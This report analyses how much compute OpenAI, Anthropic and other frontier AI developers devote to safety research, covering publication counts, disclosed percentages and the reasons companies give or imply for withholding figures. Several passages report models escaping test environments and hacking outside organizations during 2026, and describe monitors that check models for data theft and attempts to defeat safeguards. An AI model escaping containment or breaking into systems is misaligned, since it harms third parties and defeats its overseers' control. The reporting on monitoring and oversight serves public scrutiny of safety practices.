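The Future of Life Institute's own count produced different results. The institute extended a list by Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, to May 2026. The list includes only technical research relevant to extreme risks and leaves out capability research and the reports that companies publish with new models.

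| Company | Items sorted by title | Trend in the safety share of those items | Safety publications on the institute's list, 2023 / 2024 / 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59 blog posts, 2016–2025 | Rising | 2 / 12 / 9 |
| Anthropic | 86 blog posts, 2021–2025 | Falling | 7 / 11 / 20 |
| Google DeepMind | 233 papers, from 2023 | Rising slightly | 13 / 11 / 9 |

Anthropic's safety publications nearly tripled on the institute's list, but their share fell in the index. This can happen when a company publishes more safety research but increases its product posts even faster. The analyst suggested that the teams behind products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, may simply have become more vocal. Google DeepMind's safety publications fell on the institute's list, while their share rose slightly in the index.

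The blogs and the index also differ in what they include. A company blog shows what the company wants the public to notice, and OpenAI seems to have a higher bar for posting than Anthropic does. A publication index is closer to a full record of what researchers wrote, including work that would never get a blog post, such as papers on scientific applications. Google DeepMind's lower share may therefore be due more to the index than to the company's priorities. The analyst advised readers to discount the gap for this reason, and thought the DeepMind share was probably closer to how researchers there divide their time.

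The blog results are less reliable because the samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts cover about ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post would change an average year's share by about 17 percentage points. The language model also had only titles to work from, which are often not enough to classify dual-purpose work.

Omissions can also skew outside counts. A count of Anthropic's main blog would miss posts that appear only on its separate website for alignment research. OpenAI opened a similar site in December 2025. Companies also keep most of the research behind their best models secret, because competitors could use it. Safety research is less commercially sensitive, so it probably makes up a larger share of the research companies publish than of the research they do. This bias would be strongest for a company that publishes little besides safety research.

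### From people and papers to compute

Even an accurate staff count would not give a safety share of compute. To convert one into the other, one would need to know how much compute a safety researcher uses compared with other researchers. If s is the share of research staff who work on safety, and r is the compute an average safety researcher uses divided by the compute an average researcher on other work uses, then:

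safety share of research compute = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + 1 − s)

If a tenth of a company's researchers work on safety and use as much compute per person as everyone else, they use 10 percent of research compute. Their share falls to 2.7 percent if they use a quarter as much per person, and rises to 18 percent if they use twice as much. No public source gives the ratio of compute per safety researcher to compute per other researcher for any frontier developer. The ratio probably varies a lot between teams, since a researcher who studies a small model needs far fewer chips than one who trains large models to test an oversight method. A team may also not get the chips it asks for, as happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team.

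Publication counts are an even less direct measure of compute. A paper that took an afternoon on a single chip counts the same as one that took weeks on thousands. Failed experiments also use compute but often lead to no paper. Papers can also come out long after the experiments, so one year's count partly reflects compute used the year before.

Outside counts are better at showing that a company does very little safety research than at showing how much a more active company does. xAI is the clearest case: the institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, the institute's list has no safety publications from xAI, and the company answered neither Olson nor the 2026 survey. Its silence and empty publication list make a large safety research program unlikely, although the company could be working in private. For Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the counts show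 that safety research programs exist and produce research, but not whether they use 1 percent or 15 percent of research compute. In September 2026, six months after Olson's column, Anthropic published its own figure.

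## The partial figures OpenAI gave in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI gave three figures about its use of compute, the first two before Anthropic published its percentage. None is the share of compute that goes to safety research.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Figure | Percentage of what | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Mark Chen, chief research officer | "The majority" | OpenAI's compute and investment | Long-term, foundational research of every kind |
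| August 18 | OpenAI, in a company post | Roughly 20% | The inference compute that OpenAI monitors | The cost of running the monitors |
| September 30 | Chen, in an interview | 5% to 10% | OpenAI's computing resources | Compute moved from training to safety work, including monitoring |

### Most compute to long-term research

In his February statement, Chen was responding to a complaint about products, not safety. Ten current and former employees had told the Financial Times that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", and those who didn't work on language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research,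 left in January after the leadership rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, according to people close to him.

Chen rejected this account, saying that long-term, foundational research still took "the majority of our compute and investment" and included hundreds of projects that looked beyond any single product. He is in a position to know, because he helps decide which research ideas get compute, according to the introduction to Core Memory's podcast interview with him, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025).

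But long-term research is distinct from product work, and it can include research on capabilities as well as safety. The long-term goal Chen named, an automated researcher, could speed up both. A company could put 60 percent of its compute into long-term research without putting any of it into safety. The category also leaves out some safety work, such as testing a model that is about to launch.

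It is also unclear whether Chen meant a majority of all compute or only of research compute. OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 was split about evenly between research and serving customers, according to the reported figures that Epoch AI used. If that was still true in February and Chen meant all compute, long-term research took nearly the whole research half, leaving almost nothing for research on improving ChatGPT. That would be the reverse of what the ten employees described. More likely, Chen meant research compute, or he used "long-term" broadly enough to include most work on new models.

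### What monitoring costs

OpenAI gave its August and September figures after a break-in. In July 2026, its models escaped from a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, along with four services that OpenAI did not name (Fortune, 2026). On August 7, OpenAI also found early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might meet the "critical" threshold for cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it secured its research systems.

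Some early descriptions of the response had no numbers. An OpenAI speaker at the Black Hat security conference said that "numerous teams are dropping everything" to help prevent a repeat, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). The first number came on August 18, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored" and added that the overhead varied substantially between workloads.

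The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of data theft, unauthorized access or attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Because the investigators run only on what the detectors flag, the system presumably uses more compute when a model behaves worse or a detector is too sensitive. A more accurate detector could reduce the compute needed without making anyone less safe.

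The inference in OpenAI's estimate includes the attempts a model makes at tasks during reinforcement learning, when it learns from rewards, and is not mainly for serving customers. In August OpenAI required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. For Astra, it required monitoring of all inference with tools. OpenAI did not say how much of its compute this covered, so the 20 percent can't be converted into a share of its total compute. If a developer uses 10 of its 100 units of compute for monitored inference, monitoring takes 2 more units, and if it uses 40, monitoring takes 8 more.

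Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, correctly described the figure as an addition to the compute used by whatever the system covers. She also reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gave the right denominator in one sentence, but the next described "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster" policing other models. Even if a cluster ran only monitored inference, the monitors would take a sixth of it, not a fifth, because they would use 20 units of compute for every 100 used by the inference itself.

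OpenAI was already monitoring internal deployments of its frontier models and the reinforcement learning runs it considered riskiest before July, so monitoring compute grew by less than the full overhead. The overhead figure is unrelated to the 20 percent in OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

### The shift of 5 to 10 percent

On September 30 MIT Technology Review published an interview with Chen. According to the summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he said that OpenAI had shifted between 5 and 10 percent of its computing resources from training toward safety work, including monitoring. This is a paraphrase, and the amount would be smaller if Chen meant 5 to 10 percent of training compute rather than of all compute. If training takes 40 of a company's 100 units of compute, for example, the shift would be 2 to 4 units rather than 5 to 10.

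If Chen meant 5 to 10 percent of all OpenAI's computing power, the shift amounted to roughly 87,000 to 174,000 H100 equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. That is about as much as the whole company had two years earlier.

Chen gave the size of the change but not the starting level. The table shows the same change applied to two hypothetical developers.

| | Safety share of all compute before | After a shift of 5 points | After a shift of 10 points | Safety compute multiplied by |
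|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 1% | 6% | 11% | 6 to 11 |
| Developer B | 20% | 25% | 30% | 1.25 to 1.5 |

Chen's statement would fit a developer that had neglected safety and then changed course, but also one that had long made safety a large part of its work and then added to it. After the shift, the second developer could still be devoting more than four times as large a share of its compute to safety as the first. The statement implies only a minimum total. If he meant all compute, at least 5 percent of it was going to safety work and monitoring by late September.

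The minimum for safety research alone is lower, because the shift includes monitoring. If monitoring adds an overhead of 20 percent and a quarter of OpenAI's compute went to inference that it had only just begun to monitor, monitoring alone would account for 5 percentage points of the shift. If half did, it would account for 10. Either would be a lot of newly monitored inference, but Chen also said that OpenAI now monitored all its training runs, which sounds broader than the August rule. Much of the shift could therefore be monitoring, with safety research growing only a little.

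Because of this overlap, adding the August and September figures would count some monitoring twice. It would also combine a percentage of monitored inference with a percentage of all compute. Subtracting the September shift from the February majority doesn't work either. Some of the compute that OpenAI took from training may never have been part of long-term research, and some of the safety work that received it may itself be long-term research.

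OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, posted on September 6, 2026, reports that compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply after July 20, when the company shut down a service that training depended on and then restored it with new restrictions. From then until August 6, most of the compute in Astra-class reinforcement learning experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

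The new limits on Astra from August 7 instead shifted most of the affected compute to other models. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, making up for about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models went from about a quarter of the reinforcement learning compute in the analysis to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI said researchers had found other uses for compute they could no longer use on Astra.

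Restrictions on training one model are therefore poor evidence that compute moved to safety. The data cover one week and only some workloads, so they don't contradict Chen. The shift he described could have happened later or elsewhere in the company. But the data do raise a problem of classification, because a reinforcement learning run that tests a new safeguard is both training and safety work. If Chen counted such runs, the shift would be partly temporary.

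### Whether OpenAI has published a total

OpenAI does not appear to have published a total safety share by late November 2026. It published a figure for staff time that month, in a second report also titled *Research acceleration* (2026). Documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent from January to September, because OpenAI hired people and existing researchers moved to this work. The growth sped up after the company responded to the Hugging Face break-in.

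OpenAI again reported a change without the starting level, but it added that safety and alignment had the largest absolute increase of all its major research areas. If safety began with 100 workweeks and gained 77, an area that began with 1,000 must have gained fewer than 77, or less than 7.7 percent. Safety therefore probably did not start from a tiny base, unless OpenAI's other research areas barely grew. Workweeks measure staff time, so they don't show safety's share of compute.

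OpenAI has also extended its monitoring since August. By November 18, monitoring covered frontier models in most internal and external deployment settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The August estimate was for a system that mostly covered training and evaluations, and the overhead of monitoring customers' requests may be quite different. The wider coverage alone would probably have raised the share of computing power that goes to safety, if monitoring is counted as safety.

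Two days earlier, OpenAI announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, had begun assessments inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists their subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Assessors could learn a lot about how well a monitor works without finding out what share of OpenAI's compute goes to safety.

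OpenAI could probably calculate a total. For its September report, it sorted chip allocation by class of model and identified which Astra-class runs were meant to test safety and security changes. Doing the same for the whole company would take more work and a rule for counting dual-purpose projects, such as training a model not to cheat on its tasks. Chen could have known the size of the shift without knowing the total, for instance if OpenAI had reassigned a certain number of chips.

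## Anthropic's 6 percent figure

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research from July 13 to 20 went to safety work. For the part of that research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. OpenAI had by then disclosed only a cost for monitoring and a majority share for long-term research of all kinds, so Anthropic's estimate was the first figure from either company for how much of a stated total went to safety.

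Five days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published an essay calling on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In the September 17 post, Anthropic proposed three measurements that could support a slowdown: how much AI research is done by AI, how well a developer oversees its agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic included the third because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic said developers could use such a measurement to reserve compute for safety work or to limit the share available to AI research agents.

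### What the two percentages are shares of

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it excludes the chips that serve customers. *אנתרופיק מציגה* (2026), a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, describes the underlying data as a snapshot of how Anthropic used all its compute that week. Anthropic can therefore presumably also calculate safety's share of all its compute.

Epoch AI estimates that research made up about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. If that split still held in July 2026, 6 percent of research compute was about 3.6 percent of all compute. That share of Anthropic's total computing power at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, is roughly 43,000 H100 equivalents, or between 30,000 and 62,000 across the estimate's 90 percent interval. The real number in July was probably higher, because the company had kept adding chips.

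The 12 percent is a share of a smaller total, the compute used for research that AI carried out. Both percentages describe the same week, and the 12 percent is neither the upper end of a range nor a later value of the 6 percent. Together, the two figures also limit how much of Anthropic's research compute AI-driven research can have used. The table shows what the safety share of the remaining research must have been for the overall figure to be 6 percent.

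| AI-driven part of research compute | Safety share of that part | Safety share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% | 0% |

AI-driven research can't have used much more than half of research compute, because safety's overall share would then have exceeded 6 percent. Anthropic's better-known finding that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development doesn't show which row is closest, because it measures work in August rather than compute in July.

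At least two things could explain why the safety share was higher in AI-driven research. Anthropic may give its agents proportionally more safety work than its human researchers. Or the largest training runs, which use many chips to make models more capable, may mostly fall outside the AI-driven part. In that case, the 12 percent would partly reflect which jobs were left out of the total, and would not mean that safety's share grows as AI takes over more research.

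EconoTimes describes the 12 percent as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. But Soni, Globes and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all describe it as safety's share of AI-driven research, so EconoTimes probably misread the figure.

The "safety monitoring" in Ghaffary's Bloomberg report refers to the oversight of agents, which Anthropic measured separately and reported in units other than compute. According to Business Today, an online monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and a second system reviews the agents' transcripts and flags one or two in every thousand. Human reviewers receive about 50 high-priority cases a week.

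The 6 percent may still include some monitoring. The agents that Anthropic monitors do research and engineering, so the company could have counted the compute used to check them as research compute spent on safety. Even then, the figure would be a share of research compute, and it would exclude the classifiers that screen customers' requests.

### How Anthropic classified the work

To calculate the share, Anthropic had to decide which of its research workloads were safety work. It called the results conservative because, under the rule described earlier, work that serves safety and capability equally counts as capability work. The rule's effect depends on how much of this work there is. Suppose that, of 100 units of research compute, 3 go to safety work with no capability benefit, 3 to work that mostly serves safety, and 5 to work that serves both aims equally. The safety share would be 6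 percent under the rule, and 11 percent if the last group counted as safety work.

| Rule for dual-purpose work | Units counted as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Any capability benefit makes it capability work | 3 | 3% |
| Equal benefit makes it capability work | 6 | 6% |
| Equal benefit is split in half | 8.5 | 8.5% |
| Equal benefit makes it safety work | 11 | 11% |

The second row is Anthropic's rule, if Anthropic counted in full the work that mostly serves safety. Its figure is conservative compared with the two rows below it but generous compared with the first row, which follows the rule Dean and Larsen propose. A reader can't tell how far the 6 percent would move under another rule, or whether it could rise further than it could fall, without knowing how much compute went to each kind of dual-purpose work.

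Dean and Larsen's proposal also includes a sample disclosure with invented numbers, in which 64 percent of all compute goes to capability research and 4 percent to other research. Other research therefore gets about 6 percent of research compute. This is the same as Anthropic's figure, but an invented example does not support Anthropic's estimate.

Anthropic classified its own work, and it benefits from looking careful. It decided whether borderline projects were equally useful for both aims or slightly more useful for safety. But it could easily have published a larger number by counting the evenly balanced work as safety or by including the monitoring of customers' requests. It did neither, which is some evidence that it was not seeking the highest figure it could defend.

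Wheatley reports that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other developers could use them. According to Business Today, the company acknowledged that the field has no standard methodology. A shared rule alone would not make the figures comparable, because two developers could agree to exclude work that serves safety and capability equally but disagree about which work that is. Business Today also reports that Anthropic warned about using AI systems to evaluate AI-produced work. The same problem would arise if a developer used its own model to sort research jobs into safety and capability.

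### What one week can show

The sample covers a single week, and a safety share can change a lot from week to week. By Epoch AI's estimates, 1 percent of Anthropic's research compute was about 7,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A safety team that ran one experiment on that many chips for a week would have raised the share from 6 to 7 percent. A large training run would lower the share if the company used chips that normally serve customers, because research compute would grow while safety compute stayed the same.

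The timing also matters because Anthropic changed its safety work soon afterwards. After reviewing 141,000 test runs, it disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* (2026). It then paused testing of unreleased models' hacking abilities with outside partners for several weeks. Before resuming, it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* (2026).

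These changes could have moved the safety share in either direction. New safeguards need experiments, which use compute. But the company also paused tests of dangerous abilities as a precaution, and because those tests are safety work, the pause would have reduced the compute that went to safety. The July figure is best treated as an estimate for a week before the response began, and it may be too low or too high for the rest of 2026.

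Anthropic's main caveat is that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The formula that relates staff to compute shows that a 6 percent share of research compute could correspond to very different shares of research staff. If safety researchers use as much compute per person as their colleagues, 6 percent of research staff work on safety. The share is about 11 percent if they use half as much, about 20 percent if they use a quarter as much, and about 3 percent if they use twice as much.

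Even with this caveat, 6 percent may be too little. The Superalignment team's experience at OpenAI suggests that a shortage of compute can hold safety research back. To judge whether 6 percent is enough, it would help to know how many of the safety teams' requests for chips Anthropic turned down.

### Reactions to the disclosure

Soni called Anthropic's measurements one of the most detailed public views of how a leading company develops AI. Most of the attention went to the finding that Claude leads a quarter of the research, and critics said more about Amodei's plan for a slowdown than about the 6 percent figure.

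One objection to the plan also applies to the compute figure. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), a commentary on Amodei's first essay, points out that the only thing Anthropic committed to do alone was to let outsiders examine it. Slowing down depended on agreements with competitors and governments. In the September 17 post, Anthropic similarly wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. But a developer can move compute to safety without an agreement if it accepts slower progress on its products. Publishing the share did not commit Anthropic to raising it.

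Another objection is to using compute to measure progress. An employee of METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, argued in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus that much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from having more of it. The comment, which appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), was about measures for a slowdown, but it also applies to the safety share. If capability researchers learn to get the same result with half the chips, they can do twice as much with the same allocation, while the safety share stays at 6 percent.

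Anthropic's strategy, which Amodei calls a "race to the top", is to show that responsible practices are possible and let competition for staff and customers push other companies to adopt them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in it. A published safety share could spread in this way. But the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticizes Anthropic's standard more broadly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), calling it "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, competitors that matched its 6 percent would be copying a level that is too low, though they would at least have published their own shares.

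### Promised updates and outside evaluators

Soni and Globes both report that Anthropic promised to keep publishing the measurements, but neither gives a schedule. The company has also started a public benefit report, in which it promises an annual account of its progress toward its charter, including on the technical problems of AI safety (Anthropic, 2026). That report would be a natural place to repeat the compute figure. Anthropic does not seem to have published a second figure by the end of November 2026, and EconoTimes was still reporting the July estimate as news on October 25.

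Repeating the measurement would help even if Anthropic kept classifying its own work. If it used the same rule each time, errors in the rule would partly cancel out when readers compared one week with another. Readers could then see whether the share was rising or falling without having to accept the 6 percent figure itself. This would not work if Anthropic gradually broadened what it counts as safety, which is one reason to want outsiders to check.

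Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators from several organizations work inside the company to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics. These include the kind of metrics in the September post, so the evaluators' work would cover the safety share. Under the terms Amodei set out, as reported by Infobae, evaluators would have desks, entry badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without editorial control by Anthropic. The company could remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they were unfavorable.

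The right to remove sensitive information could matter here, because competitors could learn what Anthropic is working on from a detailed breakdown of its research compute. But the company has already published the two percentages, so it would be hard to argue that an evaluator's verdict on their accuracy is too sensitive to release. No evaluator appears to have published such a verdict by the end of November.

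### Moving staff to safety work

On November 30, in a second essay on pacing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* (2026) that Amodei also described two transfers of employees to safety and security projects. CNA reported another transfer, which Anthropic had announced in August.

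| Announced | Employees | Came from | Moved to |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 31 | About 150 | Product engineering | Security |
| November 30, already done | Dozens | Mainly reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |
| November 30, under way | More than 100, including some senior technical leaders | Not specified in Mathur's account | The same kinds of project |

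The transfers from reinforcement learning and pre-training are the most significant because those teams make models more capable. Moving their people directly sets back Anthropic's next model, while moving a product engineer to security mostly delays a product.

Anthropic had declined in March to say how many people worked on safety, so the numbers Amodei gave for staff who moved show little about the new total. Another 100 people would nearly double the 119 safety staff Glass.ai had found at the company, but Anthropic called that estimate materially too low, so the percentage increase was probably smaller. The announcement also combines safety research with security and monitoring. If most of the 100 went to security, the number of alignment researchers may have grown only slightly.

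The transfers may have little effect on the safety share of compute. Amodei said that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and an engineer who fixes such issues needs far fewer chips than one who trains models. But someone who moves from the pre-training team to alignment might need many chips, since pre-training staff know how to run very large experiments.

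The training delay could affect the share more. If Anthropic had set chips aside for the November run, it could use them until January to run safety experiments, serve more customers or do other capability research. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* (2026), a Russian account of the essay, notes that smaller-scale work was continuing and would let the company make up part of the lost time. A safety share measured in December could therefore be quite different from one measured after the large run begins, even if the safety teams had the same number of chips both times.

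### How other developers responded

OpenAI has responded to the calls for openness with different kinds of information. The day before Anthropic's post, it said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models, according to Soni. Two weeks after the post, Mark Chen gave his figure of 5 to 10 percent for the computing resources OpenAI had shifted toward safety. This figure isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's 6 percent, because it included monitoring and described how much OpenAI had shifted, not the total share that went to safety.

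OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later reported its models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity on OpenAI's main test data fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for its recent models. Pachocki wrote that publishing these results gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

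Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. OpenAI's disclosure did reveal more about capability, but it did not show how much the company spends on safety. Two companies could have models with equal perplexity scores and very different safety shares. The scores are also hard to compare. Mowshowitz notes that they depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, and that perplexity covers only the first stage of training.

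The reported responses from Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI addressed the proposed slowdown, and none included the share of computing power that goes to safety research. Globes reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, supported Amodei's call. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued instead that AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers to ensure their models are safe, according to Ghaffary. Evaluators with enough access could calculate Meta's share, but Zuckerberg's proposal, as reported, does not include publishing it.

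## Why developers decline

No frontier developer appears to have said in public why it doesn't publish a safety share. Companies have come closest to explaining when answering other questions, such as how many people they have working on safety. The other reasons in the table are inferences from companies' behavior or from what people have said about similar disclosures.

| Reason | Stated or inferred | Basis |
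|---|---|---|
| Safety work is spread across teams | Stated | Replies from Anthropic and Google DeepMind about staff numbers, and from OpenAI about its 20 percent pledge |
| Compute misrepresents safety effort | Stated, but not as a reason to decline | Anthropic's caveat to its own 6 percent figure |
| The figure would reveal research strategy | Inferred | Developers' general secrecy about research |
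| A published number becomes a promise | Inferred | Criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic over earlier commitments |
| A number could create legal exposure before a share sale | Inferred | A lawyer's comment on another kind of disclosure |
| A low number harms the first company to publish | Inferred | Reactions to figures from Anthropic |

All six could have applied to Anthropic, and it published a figure anyway, so its case helps to test how strong each reason is.

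### Safety work spread across teams

Anthropic told Olson that safety was part of all its key teams, and OpenAI gave the senators a similar answer about its pledge. In 2024, Georgetown University researchers classed only 2 percent of AI research as safety research. In *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, Semafor expected technology companies to respond with the same argument, that they build safety into all their work. It quoted Altman as saying that "more and more of the company thinks about those issues all the time".

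This argument has some merit. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the share filing that Mowshowitz examines in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If each of them spent 5 percent of their time on safety, that would equal 265 full-time jobs, more than twice the 119 people Glass.ai found. A search for full-time safety staff would miss all of this work.

The argument is much weaker for compute. People rarely record how they divide their time, but a company can measure the chip time each job uses and log who started it. It can then sort the jobs without deciding which teams are safety teams. Anthropic did this for a week in July, four months after telling Olson that safety was not confined to one function. Sorting is slower and produces more borderline cases when safety work is spread across teams, but a company could still publish a range.

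Google DeepMind has used a similar defense against an outside rating. In 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. DeepMind replied that the report didn't take all of its safety efforts into account, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Any outside measurement probably misses some of a company's safety efforts, and readers can't judge how much that matters unless the company says what was missed.

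### What a competitor could learn

AI developers typically refuse to explain how they develop their models or what data they use, as Olson noted in the column that Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* She also cited a late-2025 Stanford University study suggesting they had become more opaque. Developers may treat the share of computing power they spend on safety research as confidential, like their other research, though none appears to have given this as its reason for withholding the figure.

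The best case for secrecy is that a share reveals more when someone combines it with other figures:

safety budget = safety share of research compute × research's portion of compute spending × compute spending

Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in computing and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026). If research took 60 percent of this, as Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 imply, and safety took 6 percent of the research compute, safety research would have used about $320 million of compute in six months. The estimate would be about $270 million if research took half of the spending, and about $375 million if it took 70 percent. All three estimates assume that the week Anthropic measured in July was typical.

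Outsiders know OpenAI's projected compute spending but not what share goes to safety research. Epoch AI notes that Greg Brockman testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so each percentage point would be worth about $500 million.

A competitor would gain little from knowing a developer's safety compute budget, because it shows neither which problems the safety teams are working on nor which methods succeed. The competitor could subtract it from the total to estimate how much compute is left for capability research, but the total is much less certain. The high end of Epoch AI's range for Anthropic is twice the low end. If the competitor knew only that the safety share was between 2 and 15 percent, learning that it was 6 percent would change its estimate of the remaining research compute by about a tenth at most.

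More frequent or detailed figures would reveal more. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. A competitor might see the safety share fall suddenly and guess that a large training run had begun, or find a promising idea in the project descriptions. Secrecy is a reasonable objection to that level of detail but a poor one to an annual percentage. OpenAI has already published information arguably more sensitive than that, including how it moved chips between classes of models.

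Companies also withhold some of their safety research. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay, calls this "safety hoarding" when the motive is commercial. The essay notes that much work may go unpublished for other reasons, such as lack of time or the risk of misuse. Its evidence about AI developers is mostly anecdotal, but it cites a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. The essay also cites a 2025 study of self-driving cars, in which companies were reluctant to share crash data for competitive reasons.

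Withholding a paper is only partly comparable to withholding the share of computing power spent on safety. Competition is a better reason to withhold a paper, because it may contain a method that competitors can copy, than to withhold a percentage. Keeping a paper secret can also do more direct harm, because another developer may release a model that the method would have made safer. Fear of embarrassment and the effort of preparing something for publication are reasons to withhold either.

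### Whether compute misrepresents the effort

When Anthropic published its figure, it warned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. The same concern could lead other companies to withhold theirs.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, treat work that needs little compute as negligible. This makes sense for the slowdown their definition is meant for, because the aim is to limit the compute that goes into improving capabilities. A measure of safety effort that did the same would leave out some of the most useful work. A company under pressure to raise the share of compute it spends on safety could also run large experiments it doesn't need.

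A caveat beside the figure can address most doubts about compute as a measure, as Anthropic's example shows. A company could also publish staff numbers, which would give some credit to research that needs few chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all declined to give Olson those numbers, so doubts about compute can't fully explain why companies decline to disclose.

### Promises and lawsuits

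OpenAI's 20 percent pledge led to critical press coverage and a letter from five senators, which gave other developers a reason to be wary of publishing percentages. Even if a company only reports its current share, outsiders may expect it to maintain that share. If a developer's safety compute doubles from 6 to 12 units while its research compute triples from 100 to 300, its safety share falls from 6 to 4 percent, and the press would probably report this as a cut.

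Anthropic has also been criticized for changing its commitments. In early 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets conditions for releasing frontier models, and dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that almost all mainstream coverage described this as abandoning or weakening the company's core safety promises. He argued that walking back even a soft commitment has a downside. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the changes, maintained that specific commitments had been a mistake and that aspirational goals were better. A company that agreed with him might avoid publishing any number that outsiders could hold it to.

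But the criticism of both companies was about what they had promised to do. A developer can publish a figure for a past week without promising anything, though it still has reason to fear doing so if it expects its share to fall.

Publishing a number may also carry legal risk, especially before a share sale, because a percentage is easier to prove false than a claim that safety is a priority. The evidence that this deters developers is indirect, since it concerns plans for containing a model that tries to escape human control, not compute. Lily Li, a lawyer who specializes in privacy and AI, thinks companies are reluctant to publish these plans in full partly because overly specific commitments could lead to deceptive-advertising lawsuits if the companies don't meet them, Inc. Russia (2026) reports.

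The State of AI, an online publication, describes a related dilemma for a company writing a share prospectus. Plaintiffs could quote frank language about catastrophic risk against the company, while milder language could contradict what its own researchers say in public.

The timing of Anthropic's disclosure suggests that legal risk is not a decisive reason for declining. Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had submitted a confidential draft filing for a share sale. It then published the 6 percent figure before publicly filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26.

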